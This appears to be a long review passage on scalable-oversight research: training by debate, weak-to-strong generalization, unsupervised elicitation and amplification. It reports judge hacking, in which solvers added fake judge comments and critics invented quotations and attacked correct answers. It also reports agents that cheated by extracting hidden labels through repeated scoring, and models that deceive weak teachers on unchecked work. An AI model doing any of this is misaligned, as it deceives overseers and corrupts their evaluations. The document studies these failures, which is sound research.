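Radhakrishnan's attempt to train debaters in 2023 didn't make judges significantly more accurate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) reported the first success. The debates were about stories from the QuALITY dataset that the judge couldn't read. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model first learned to imitate debates by people and by GPT-4. It then debated copies of itself and was trained to favour speeches that made the judge, a fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo, more confident in the speaker's side.

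Training the models to debate raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, while training consultants to persuade the judge unopposed produced no such gain. Most of debate's advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge read two consultants, one arguing for each answer, who didn't see each other's speeches. The judge therefore seems to have benefited more from reading both sides than from the debaters' rebuttals.

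Arnesen's team told each debater which answer to defend, so the experiment couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers of its own. The 2026 experiments let the model choose its answer. (The attempt by Guan and Hou to train the more complicated prover-estimator protocol barely changed their models.)

### Better solutions, worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their work with a similar experiment that Wells and colleagues ran at about the same time. Wells's team trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, on the harder competition problems in the MATH dataset. The model wrote a solution as proposer and then, as critic, tried to convince a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B, that the solution was wrong. In a longer version, the proposer could reply, and the critic then had the last word. For comparison, the team also trained the model without a critic, once on the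 judge's verdicts and once on the correct answers.

Accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With the Llama judge, both versions of debate led to accuracy between that from training on the judge's verdicts alone and that from training on correct answers, as the team had hoped.

In the longer debates, the Llama judge's agreement with the truth fell sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh language, for example complaining that it was incomplete as a proof. In the longer debates, it first agreed that the solution looked right, then denounced it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The same thing happened more slowly when the Qwen model itself was the judge.

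The solutions probably kept improving because training compares several solutions to the same problem, so correct ones only have to do better than wrong ones. If the judge approves 10% of the correct solutions and 5% of the wrong ones, for example, correct solutions still get twice as much reward on average, and the proposer can learn from that. But the signal is weak, and it disappears if the critic learns to win every time.

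The accuracy gain is only suggestive, since the results come from a single random seed and the team put more effort into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts. The critic's behaviour is harder to dismiss because it appeared with both judges.

### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues published their results in August 2026. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class as the policy and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, kept frozen, as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students, and the team held back half for validation. On its own, the judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the training a weaker model supervised a stronger one.

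Training by debate worked as follows:

1. The policy acts as the solver. It reasons privately and then writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The same model, with a different prompt, acts as the critic. It reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a critique. Most runs limited the critique to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty for going over.
3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
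4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. Training updates the shared model on its results in both roles.

The RLAIF baseline had no critic. Another run rewarded the solver according to an answer key, which gives a rough ceiling on performance. In the other runs, the team used the key only to measure results.

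To detect judge hacking, the team tracked the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FN are the numbers of correct answers the judge approves and rejects, and FP and TN are the numbers of wrong answers it approves and rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 out of 100 answers are correct. One judge approves 70 of the correct answers and 20 of the wrong ones, and another approves 60 of the correct answers and 10 of the wrong ones. Both judges are right 75% of the time, but the first has an MCC of 0.19, because it approves almost everything, and the second has an MCC of 0.38. The MCC also falls when a judge rejects too many correct answers, as Wells's judges did.

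In the baseline, the solver's reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to add fake comments from the judge or the critic to its solutions. These appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in almost all by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver didn't develop these tricks, although it still skipped steps and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

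| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate therefore closed a little under half of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

PGR = (74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45

The 45% is imprecise because the ceiling comes from a single run. That run's true peak could plausibly be as low as 75.9%, which would raise the share to about 66%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has a higher peak than RLAIF, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

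Accuracy after the peak matters more than the two-point gain. In the baseline, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, whereas in the debate runs it levelled off and stayed there. A developer with an answer key could stop the baseline at its best point, but wouldn't need an AI judge. The developer of the agent that wrote the example paper with the leaked test questions has no key and sees only a rising reward, so there's no obvious point to stop. A method that stays near its best accuracy is much safer to use here than one that reaches almost the same accuracy and then gets worse.

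Some of this stability may come from slower learning. The team cut the learning rate by three-quarters to keep debate training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver. Both changes would delay judge hacking even if the critic did nothing useful. The runs did continue well past the accuracy plateau, which began about 40% of the way through training, but a baseline trained equally slowly would make the case more convincing.

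### Weaker judges and bad instructions

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its verdict to fewer than fifty words. Without a critic, the solver quickly fooled this judge. Adding a critique helped, and adding a rebuttal from the solver helped further. With both, accuracy nearly matched that of the normal judge with a critique alone. A rebuttal did not help the normal judge, which was already performing well.

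The debates themselves were less reassuring, because the critic mostly bluffed when it faced the weakened judge. It made up quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and wrote in bold and capital letters. The solver's rebuttal also used bold and capital letters and attacked the critic in accusatory language. Even so, the judge paid more attention to the mathematics after a rebuttal than after a critique alone.

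In another set of runs, the solver was prompted to give a wrong answer. Training overrode the instruction, and accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as in the normal runs. One early solution still included the remark "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". Training also overrode the instruction without a critic, so the result is mostly evidence that rewards are stronger than prompts, although debate again kept the judge more reliable afterwards. When the critic was prompted to mislead the weakened judge, it kept inventing errors and the judge kept believing them, but the solver still improved.

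Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this is a mild test of misalignment. A model that follows a bad instruction in its prompt may be much easier to correct than one that has learned a bad goal. The reward in training also worked against honesty. The default prompt told the critic to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because agreeing with the solver earned it no reward.

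Several alternatives failed:

- When the judge saw two solutions and chose the better one, judge hacking set in faster than in the baseline, because the choice often depended on something other than correctness.
- When the solver had to write short numbered steps, accuracy peaked lower and then fell faster. The team suspects that the format left less capacity for the mathematics.
- In preliminary runs, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave results similar to or worse than the baseline. So did debates that allowed a draw.

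The failure of the frozen critics is evidence for real debate. But in Arcadia's earlier best-of-N experiment, selecting stronger critiques added almost nothing, which suggested that an ordinary grader might do just as well. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the critic has to train together with the solver. However, they describe these runs only briefly, and a different fixed critic might have done better.

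The critic stopped improving after roughly the first quarter of training. To find out why, the team froze the solver and trained only the critic, using the correct answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well, but it improved slowly when its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth. So it could often recognize a mistake without being able to make the judge accept it. Gemini judges had already shown this weakness in the 2024 transcripts, where they ignored errors that losing debaters had correctly identified. If the judge is the bottleneck, a more capable critic won't necessarily earn a higher reward.

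### Why the two studies differ

| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct | Gemini 2.5 Flash class |
| Judge | Llama 3.1 8B, or the Qwen model | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | MATH, mostly within the model's reach from the start | Harder competition problems with room to improve |
| Length limit on critiques | 768 tokens, perhaps 550 words | 50 to 150 words |
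| Accuracy of solutions | Rose | Rose, then levelled off |
| Quality of the judge's verdicts | Fell during training | Stayed stable for much longer |

Kenton and colleagues point mainly to the difficulty of the problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and they think this led Wells's team to weaken it by cutting its private reasoning short. Easy problems would also encourage false criticism. If 90% of the solutions are correct, a critic can honestly report a mistake in only one in ten, but training pushes it to attack the other nine as well. On harder problems, it can win more often by finding real errors.

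But this can't be the whole explanation, because the Google DeepMind team saw the same failure on its harder problems. In preliminary runs without word limits, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem. According to Brown-Cohen and Kenton, accuracy then collapsed. The paper states that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless developers restrict the players. So both studies found that training fails when critics can write at length, and the more encouraging result depends on a word limit. The stronger judge probably helped too, since a weakened judge led to so much bluffing. No single experiment has varied the problems, the judge and the word limit one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

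The teams also disagree somewhat about how much a dishonest critic matters. Google DeepMind plans to use only the solver's first answer after training, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare the critic to a defence attorney, who must argue one side as forcefully as possible. On that view, lying is acceptable if it leads to better solutions, though they admit that the shouting "does not necessarily inspire confidence". Wells's team is more concerned about the rejection of correct solutions, which it attributes to a flawed game that gives the critic no reason to be honest and lets it speak last. Its suggestions include penalizing critics when the proposer shows that an objection is spurious, and having both sides make their final statements at the same time.

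*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) gives mathematical support to some of these worries. In its model, making the debaters opponents can be worse for learning than letting them cooperate, and a slightly unreliable judge can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy. Real judges are always somewhat unreliable. But we can't tell from the theory how large the loss would be with particular language models, and the Gemini debates beat a baseline that used the same imperfect judge.

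Word limits make it harder for the critic to overwhelm the judge, but they also restrict honest explanations of subtle errors, which are the most important errors for oversight to catch. A critic that has found the file containing the leaked test questions could report it in 50 words. If the evidence is a pattern spread over many experiments, 150 words may not be enough to explain it to a judge who can't find it alone.

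Training by debate also takes more computing resources. The Google DeepMind runs needed more training steps to reach their peak, and because one model played both roles, learning one may have interfered with learning the other. Separate models would take twice the memory. These requirements seem manageable for a large laboratory if the benefit carries over to more important tasks.

Both studies used only competition mathematics and scored only the final answer. A solution could reach the right number through bad reasoning, and Kenton and colleagues note that a judge who spots such reasoning still has to work out the correct answer to give the right verdict. They also expect it to be harder to tell sound arguments from merely persuasive ones on tasks without an objective answer. Their solver and judge were closely related models, whereas people supervising a superhuman system might fail in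 quite different ways.

For fuzzy tasks, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with a small policy and judge and using a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth. This would at least make such experiments possible. But in the study by Liu and colleagues, gpt-oss-120b had this role and gave high scores to a policy that refused to write an essay and then praised itself for refusing, so researchers would also need people to read the outputs.

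## Experiments on weak-to-strong generalization

In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model learns from a weaker model's flawed labels. This is easier to study than debate, because an experiment needs only a small model, a larger one and a dataset with known answers. The results are also easier to overrate, because researchers use the known answers in ways that would be impossible with a superhuman system.

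Researchers usually report the PGR, the share of the gap between teacher and ceiling that the student closes. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had GPT-2, a small model from 2019, teach the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-14B to say whether answers to science questions were correct. GPT-2 was right 64.7% of the time. Qwen-14B reached 77.9% after training on GPT-2's labels and 93.4% after training on correct ones:

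PGR = (77.9 − 64.7) / (93.4 − 64.7) = 13.2 / 28.7 ≈ 0.46

The student closed almost half the gap, but it still got 22% of questions wrong, compared with under 7% for the model trained on correct labels. A PGR below zero means the student did worse than its teacher.

### The original results

In 2023 Burns and colleagues used pretrained models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing to pretrain as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task:

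| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks with two possible answers | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | A "confidence loss", which raised the median from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest teachers, and above 0.4 for some pairs close in size | A chain of models, each teaching a slightly larger one |
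| Predicting which ChatGPT reply people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on the text of the conversations, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The preference task is the most relevant to oversight, because RLHF depends on a reward model that makes the same prediction, but it had the worst results. The researchers measured only the reward model's accuracy and didn't train another model against it, so their experiments can't show whether it would stay accurate under that training. In chess, PGR fell as students got larger with the same teacher, which is the wrong trend for a method meant to supervise ever stronger systems, though it rose on the language tasks.

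With the confidence loss, the student's training target is typically the average of the teacher's label and the student's own current prediction, with the prediction rounded to 1 (yes) or 0 (no). If the teacher gives a 30% chance that a research paper is sound and the student predicts that it is sound, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65. This is above 0.5, so the student can keep its prediction even though the teacher's label contradicts it.

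The confidence loss helps only if the student's answers are usually right. When Lang and colleagues used GPT-2 as the teacher on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, plain training gave a PGR of 0.04 and the confidence loss gave −0.11. Their method trains on the student's labels only where a classifier predicts that the student can answer correctly. It did better than the alternatives they tried, but its PGR was only 0.15.

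Burns and colleagues named two ways in which their setup is probably easier than the real problem. One is that GPT-4 had no particular practice at predicting the mistakes of small language models, while future models will be very good at predicting what people think and say. If people supply the labels, a model could easily learn to answer as a person would, mistakes included, even when it has a better answer.

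Superhuman knowledge may be harder to elicit than the knowledge tested in these experiments. GPT-4's pretraining text included people answering questions much like the test questions. By contrast, nobody has written text that demonstrates superhuman skills, so a model that has such skills may have learned them in a less accessible form. One experiment partly addressed this concern by using AlexNet, an old image classifier, to teach a newer vision model that had learned from unlabeled images. The student did much better than AlexNet. But people also classify images well, so the experiment is only a small step toward eliciting superhuman knowledge.

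### Why a student can beat its teacher

Suppose a teacher labels photographs of cats and dogs and gets 30% of them wrong at random. Nothing in the photographs predicts the errors, so the simplest rule a student can find is the one that separates cats from dogs, and the student will be right well over 70% of the time. Now suppose the teacher gets 30% wrong because it calls every animal photographed indoors a cat. That rule is easy to learn, so a student that trains long enough will probably learn it.

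The errors of real language models lie in between. In preliminary tests, Burns and colleagues found that students outperformed their teachers by more when the teachers' errors were harder to imitate. In the main experiments, students agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some mistakes. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, which is encouraging, although this may be because the students lacked practice at imitation.

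Training for too long made the student copy its teacher more closely. With unlimited data and enough training, it should copy the teacher perfectly, and the PGR should be zero. When the student was much stronger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best point would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but finding that point requires correct labels. Developers who train against an AI judge have the same problem.

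*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives mathematical upper and lower bounds on the student's error, and concludes that the main limits come from the teacher and the student's training objective. The student must not train for too long, and the teacher must be reasonably accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Human teachers may not be well calibrated, since Bowman's participants were overconfident.

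How much a student can gain also depends on how good its teacher is. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied very simple neural networks and found that, in favourable cases, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, which matches a limit from earlier theory. If one teacher has a tenth of another's error, its student has a hundredth of the other student's error. The method therefore helps least when the teacher is poor, which is unfortunate for oversight. In less favourable cases, the student gains less or nothing.

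Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, explain in more detail how the method can fail. They treat a strong model as a mixture of "concepts", such as different personas it could adopt. Fine-tuning should make the model use the right concept more often. The weak labels are evidence about which concept people want, but the teacher gives a flawed demonstration of it. Under these assumptions, three methods have different results:

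- If the student trains directly on the weak labels, it picks up some of the teacher's flaws, and more data won't remove them.
- In label refinement, the strong model sees the weak labels as examples and writes better ones. This usually reduces the error, but the model still gives some weight to the wrong concepts, so the error never disappears.
- An idealized method works out which of the strong model's concepts the weak labels most resemble, then trains on the strong model's own outputs for that concept. With enough data, it finds the right answer.

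The researchers tried all three methods in a small experiment, in which several weaker models taught GPT-4o-mini to adopt a persona. Direct training made its answers less accurate. Refinement kept them accurate but didn't fully transfer the persona. The third method kept the answers accurate and fully transferred the persona, but the researchers say it may be impractical for real tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

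The third method also requires the teacher's version of the right concept to be closer to that concept than to any other. This is the assumption most likely to fail in oversight. Junior reviewers' labels, for example, may fit "a paper that a junior reviewer would accept" better than "a sound paper". The method would then select the wrong concept, and collecting more labels would only increase its confidence in that concept.

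### Anthropic's automated researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reported a much higher PGR from a study in which AI agents searched for the training method. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes the study in more detail. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a newer Qwen model with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people prefer, on a dataset where some test questions came from different sources than the training questions.

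Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five days. Each had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, such as looking at the model's internal activations or changing how much weight each training example gets. The agents proposed methods, ran experiments and posted their findings to a shared forum. They couldn't see the correct labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR. They reached a PGR of 0.97 after a total of 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

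The starting directions helped a lot. Without them, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, although they still got almost three times the human score. The comparison with people isn't quite even, because the people tuned existing methods while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. The experiment is good evidence that agents can search cheaply for improvements when a program can score every attempt.

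Most of the methods rely heavily on the student's existing knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.93, searches the student's internal activations for a direction that gives consistent verdicts when the two replies swap places. It uses the teacher's labels to decide which end of that direction means "better", then gives more weight to training examples where the student and the teacher agree. Another, with a PGR of 0.78, presents each comparison to the untrained student in several ways, estimates where the teacher is likely to be wrong, and calculates corrected labels.

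The researchers then tested two of the methods on new tasks. Anthropic reports that the better one reached a PGR of 0.94 in checking mathematical answers and 0.47, about twice the human baseline, in checking code. The other reached 0.75 in mathematics but worsened performance on code. The researchers adjusted the methods' settings for these tasks but didn't change the methods themselves.

The final test, so far the only one on a model close to the frontier, used Claude Sonnet 4 with real preference data and Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, which is within the noise. The announcement calls the method tested the agents' most effective, but according to Wen and colleagues it was the one with a PGR of 0.78. They attribute the small gain to how they asked the base model for its own preferences, which produced a signal too weak to correct the labels.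 They tried only one simple way of asking, so a better attempt might succeed.

The agents could submit as often as they liked, so the test set was in effect a validation set, as the researchers acknowledge. Some of the 0.97 may come from fitting that particular set of questions. The transfer to mathematics is therefore better evidence for the methods than the 0.97. Burns's team also checked its methods against correct answers many times, but it kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks aside until the end.

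The failures also occurred where the student's untrained judgments were poor. The second method relied on these judgments, which were much worse on code than in mathematics. On Sonnet 4, the untrained preferences were too weak to be useful. A high PGR on this benchmark seems to require a student that can already give roughly the right answer when asked in the right way. Burns and colleagues warned about this easy case, and the real preference data resembled the task on which their results had been worst.

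The agents also tried to cheat. One found that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see which worked. Some agents inferred hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. The researchers disqualified these entries but say they hadn't predicted any of the tricks. More worryingly, some tricks that exploited patterns in the mathematics and coding data also worked on the test questions from different sources, so such tests can't be relied on to expose them.

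Anthropic doesn't claim that Claude can now do alignment research in general, and says it chose the problem because results can be measured with a single objective score. Chen, Wen and Kirchner later applied similar agents to ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy, that public benchmarks can also measure (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*).

### When the teacher can check only some of the work

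A more basic objection is that a student can satisfy its teacher where the teacher can check its work and behave differently elsewhere. In the example paper with the leaked test questions, junior reviewers can tell whether the tables add up and the conclusions match the figures, but they can't find a leak in 60,000 lines of code. A model that reports every flaw it knows about and a model that reports only the flaws reviewers would notice will both match every label that reviewers can get right. Where reviewers miss a flaw, training on their labels favours the second model.

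Somerstep and colleagues cite *Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang et al., 2024), a paper on strong models that deceive their weak teachers. Most experiments so far don't test for this. In them, the teacher makes some mistakes on every kind of question, the researchers can score all of the student's answers, and the student has no goal of its own that would give it a reason to treat checked and unchecked work differently. A high PGR in such an experiment is evidence about an honest student with a poor teacher, not about a deceptive student.

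One response is easy-to-hard generalization, which means training the student model only on cases with reliable labels and hoping that it applies the same standard to harder ones. Another is to use debate or amplification so that people can check a larger share of the work. Both approaches still leave some work that nobody can check, so they depend on the student generalizing as intended.

### Errors that the teacher and student share

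A student model can correct its teacher's mistakes only on questions where its own answers are better. Suppose the teacher is wrong on 30 out of 100 questions and the student, before training, is wrong on 20. If their mistakes are independent, the student is right on 24 of the teacher's 30 mistakes. If all 20 of the student's mistakes are also the teacher's, it is right on only 10. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, but training could correct far fewer mistakes in the second, because the student shares more of the teacher's mistakes and the labels on those questions match its own wrong answers.

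Models that learned from similar data are likely to share many mistakes. Even models from different developers may do so, since Zhou's panel of judges from three model families often accepted the same wrong answers. Human teachers might share almost as many mistakes with a model, because language models learn mostly from what people have written. For example, a model trained on nineteenth-century physics books would have made the same mistake about the aether as the physicists reviewing its answers.

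Burns and colleagues' experiments give some reason for optimism. The students did better than their teachers even though they probably shared many errors, since they came from the same family and had the same pretraining data. But PGR can hide shared errors. If the strong model makes a mistake even after training on correct labels, the mistake lowers the ceiling as well as the student's score, so the PGR can still be 1.

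The experiments here weren't designed to measure the effect of shared errors, but Lang and colleagues did train the same student with two teachers, GPT-2 and a smaller model from the student's own family. With plain training, the PGR on science questions was about the same for both, and on BoolQ it was higher with the related teacher (0.18 instead of 0.04). But the related teacher was also much more accurate, so the comparison can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of shared errors. A better experiment would use equally accurate teachers whose mistakes overlap with the student's to different degrees.

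### Doing without a teacher

A developer could try to avoid the teacher's errors through unsupervised elicitation, which means getting a model to report what it knows without outside labels. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues fine-tune a model on labels it generates. Their algorithm searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can predict from one another. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on small training sets, this has worked as well as training on correct labels.

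However, features other than truth can also be consistent. An older method, contrast-consistent search, looks for a direction in the model's activations that gives opposite scores to a statement and its negation, but a direction that tracks what a character in the prompt believes can do this too. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, an earlier paper from Google DeepMind, proves that arbitrary features can satisfy this method's requirement and reports experiments in which unsupervised methods found whatever feature was most prominent.

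Canavan and colleagues tested a wider range of methods under conditions that would probably arise in real use. Some methods used no labels, while others learned from correct labels on an easy task, so they also tested easy-to-hard generalization.

In one set of tests, the data had a feature more prominent than the truth. The methods had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem, and the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This made every method less accurate. When given statements by politicians and others, most methods sorted them by political leaning, even though the prompt asked which were factually correct. Minor features, such as the tense of the solution, made little difference.

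The cases a supervisor wants to catch may also be rare. The researchers tried to detect malicious sequences of computer commands when 50%, 99% or 100% of the training examples were safe. The unsupervised methods did poorly even when half the examples were malicious, partly because they picked up features such as the length of the answer. They often got worse as malicious examples became rarer. But on maths solutions, most of them were surprisingly robust to unequal numbers.

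The last set of tests mixed maths solutions with political opinions, which have no correct answer. A good method would be confident about the maths and uncertain about the politics, but many methods were at least as confident about the politics. One eventually classified all the liberal answers as correct. This is a bad sign for fuzzy tasks, where a supervisor needs to know when the model has no good answer.

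The researchers also tried combining several predictors, and combining unsupervised methods with labels from easy tasks. Both sometimes helped, but no method did well on all three problems.

The study doesn't settle the question for weak-to-strong generalization. It tests prompting and simple classifiers on model activations, using Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It includes no fine-tuning or weak-to-strong methods, and it replaces Wen and Ankner's algorithm with a substitute that needs less compute. Weak labels could also help in these cases, because if a teacher's labels match the facts better than they match political leaning, they are evidence that the developer wants the facts.

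But some weak-to-strong methods use similar ideas. The confidence loss reinforces the student's existing predictions, and the agents' method with a PGR of 0.93 starts with contrast-consistent search. On a clean benchmark, the most prominent feature in the student usually corresponds to the right answer. In real oversight, that feature might be whether a paper reaches the conclusion its readers hoped for, and the same feature may also influence the labels that human reviewers write.

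Canavan and colleagues are most concerned about failures that nobody notices. Suppose a developer uses one of these methods to find AI agents that break rules in ways people would miss. Those cases have no correct labels, so the developer can't measure the method's accuracy there, and good scores on ordinary maths or preference data would give false reassurance. The researchers recommend testing new methods on datasets that deliberately include these problems.

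## Amplification and AI critiques, from experiments to production training

Unlike weak-to-strong training, amplification tries to build a stronger supervisor by combining a person with many copies of an AI model. A more modest approach is to have an AI critic point out flaws to whoever rates the work. Research on amplification under that name has largely faded. AI critics have fared better and now supply the reward in at least one large training pipeline, though its developer was trying to improve the model's mathematics rather than its safety.

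### Amplification on toy problems

Suppose a machine shuffles 64 cards the same way every time, and we want to know where the card in position 5 ends up after 40 shuffles. We can ask an AI model where the card is after 20 shuffles, then ask where a card starting from that position is after 20 more, instead of following all 40. At first the model answers at random, so we get correct answers only to questions about two or three shuffles, which need only the table showing where one shuffle moves each card. Once the model has learned those answers, we can use it to solve questions about four to seven shuffles, and so on.

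This is one of the five puzzles that Christiano and colleagues used to test amplification in 2018. Four processes ran at the same time:

1. A decomposer splits a question into subquestions, the model answers them, and the decomposer combines the answers.
2. A second model learns to imitate the decomposer, so that a person wouldn't have to split every question.
3. The imitator and the main model answer many new questions together.
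4. The main model learns to give the combined answers directly.

The main model learned to solve all five puzzles almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers, but it used about twice as much computing per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the decomposer, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers.

The training loop uses no outside measure of a good answer. A person comparing two designs for a transit system, for example, has to decide how much cost matters relative to usefulness, and the model is supposed to learn those value judgments along with the skill. This is the main attraction for safety. In the experiments, however, a hand-written program split the puzzles, using an exact rule for each. Christiano and colleagues argued that people wouldn't have to split real tasks efficiently, since a team that does even slightly better than one copy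 of the model gives the model something to learn from.

Imitating the team's answers doesn't guarantee that the model works the same way as the team. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) proposes but does not test a version in which the person, helped by the model, also inspects the model whenever the training target changes.

### Judges who see one step at a time

Researchers don't need AI to study whether people can do the splitting. Factored cognition is the idea that many people can solve a large problem by each working on a small piece without seeing the rest. Ought (2018), a research organisation, built Mosaic, a web app for answering questions recursively, and Relay, a simpler app for seeing how people divide up work when nobody imposes a recursive structure. Ought later moved from solving tasks in pieces to checking experts' arguments in pieces, which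 seemed more manageable.

In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims and quotations, and another expert added quotations against it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim passed only if every step passed.

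| What judges saw in total | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 8% | 0% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 36% | 8% | 65% |
| The claim, subclaims and quotations | 42% | 4% | 69% |

Judging in pieces is therefore better than guessing, but these figures are inflated because Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the results. With other cut-offs, accuracy on the longest arguments ranges from 55% to 67%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and Ought says it can't tell from the data whether adding subclaims helped.

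The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film features high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "kids" and "brats", but the reviewer meant immature adults. This was clear from the whole review but not from any short quotation. With one choice of cut-offs, judges wrongly accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they failed to notice that key evidence was missing.

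These arguments had about four steps and concerned a single page of text. Missing evidence would be harder to notice in the example paper with the leaked test questions, because a reviewer who sees one file at a time can approve every file without learning that nobody compared the training data with the test questions.

### Summarizing whole books

OpenAI tried a similar division of labour with a language model. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) split novels averaging more than 100,000 words into short passages. A GPT-3 model summarized each passage, then summarized groups of summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People wrote example summaries and compared pairs of the model's summaries, and the model trained on both. The people judging a summary compared it only with the text it directly summarized, so they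 didn't have to read the book. Having them read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per data point.

For the final test, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020 and rated the summaries out of 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. Some human summaries received the same scores, but the model's were much worse on average. They often read like lists of events.

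Some errors came from splitting books into passages. When a man in *Pride and Prejudice* asked for the heroine's hand for a dance, the model reported a marriage proposal because it could see only that passage. The first round of summaries may also omit a detail that becomes important only at the end of a mystery novel.

Mistakes also built up from one level to the next. Training on all levels of the book worked no better than training on the first 10 to 13 passages and a single summary of them, and the last model trained on all levels was noticeably worse than the one before. This is disappointing because amplification is supposed to help at the higher levels. Wu and colleagues also left out the final step of amplification, training one model to go straight from book to summary. The project is good evidence that people can supervise a long task in pieces, but weak evidence that combining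 the pieces improves the result.

Wu and colleagues describe their method as a form of both amplification and recursive reward modelling, a related approach that *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* proposed in 2018. In recursive reward modelling, according to the survey *AI Alignment* (2023), people train a first agent with ordinary human feedback. That agent helps them evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps them evaluate a third, and so on. For the example paper, agents that people can already supervise would check the statistics and search for overlapping files, and a person would use their reports to score the agent that wrote the paper.

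The person and the helpers only have to judge the work, whereas in amplification they have to produce an answer for the model to copy. The 2018 proposal assumes that judging is easier than producing an answer for many tasks, but not all. For example, judging a bare yes-or-no answer is as hard as answering the question, unless the agent also has to explain its answer.

### Why the name faded

No single experiment refuted amplification. Owain Evans, who worked on Ought's film-review study, posted it on the forum LessWrong. The only commenter asked what happened to the programme and what that implies for this kind of alignment method, and nobody has replied.

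The published work suggests some reasons. Ought's judges were unreliable even on short arguments. Better language models also removed one practical motive for splitting tasks. The book model could read only 2,048 tokens at once, perhaps 1,500 words, so it had to work in pieces. Models that read far more can attempt the whole task, although the person supervising them can't read any faster. Some of the researchers also moved to a simpler kind of help, critiques written by models. William Saunders, another of Ought's researchers, led OpenAI's first large study of these critiques with Jeff Wu, who had led the book project.

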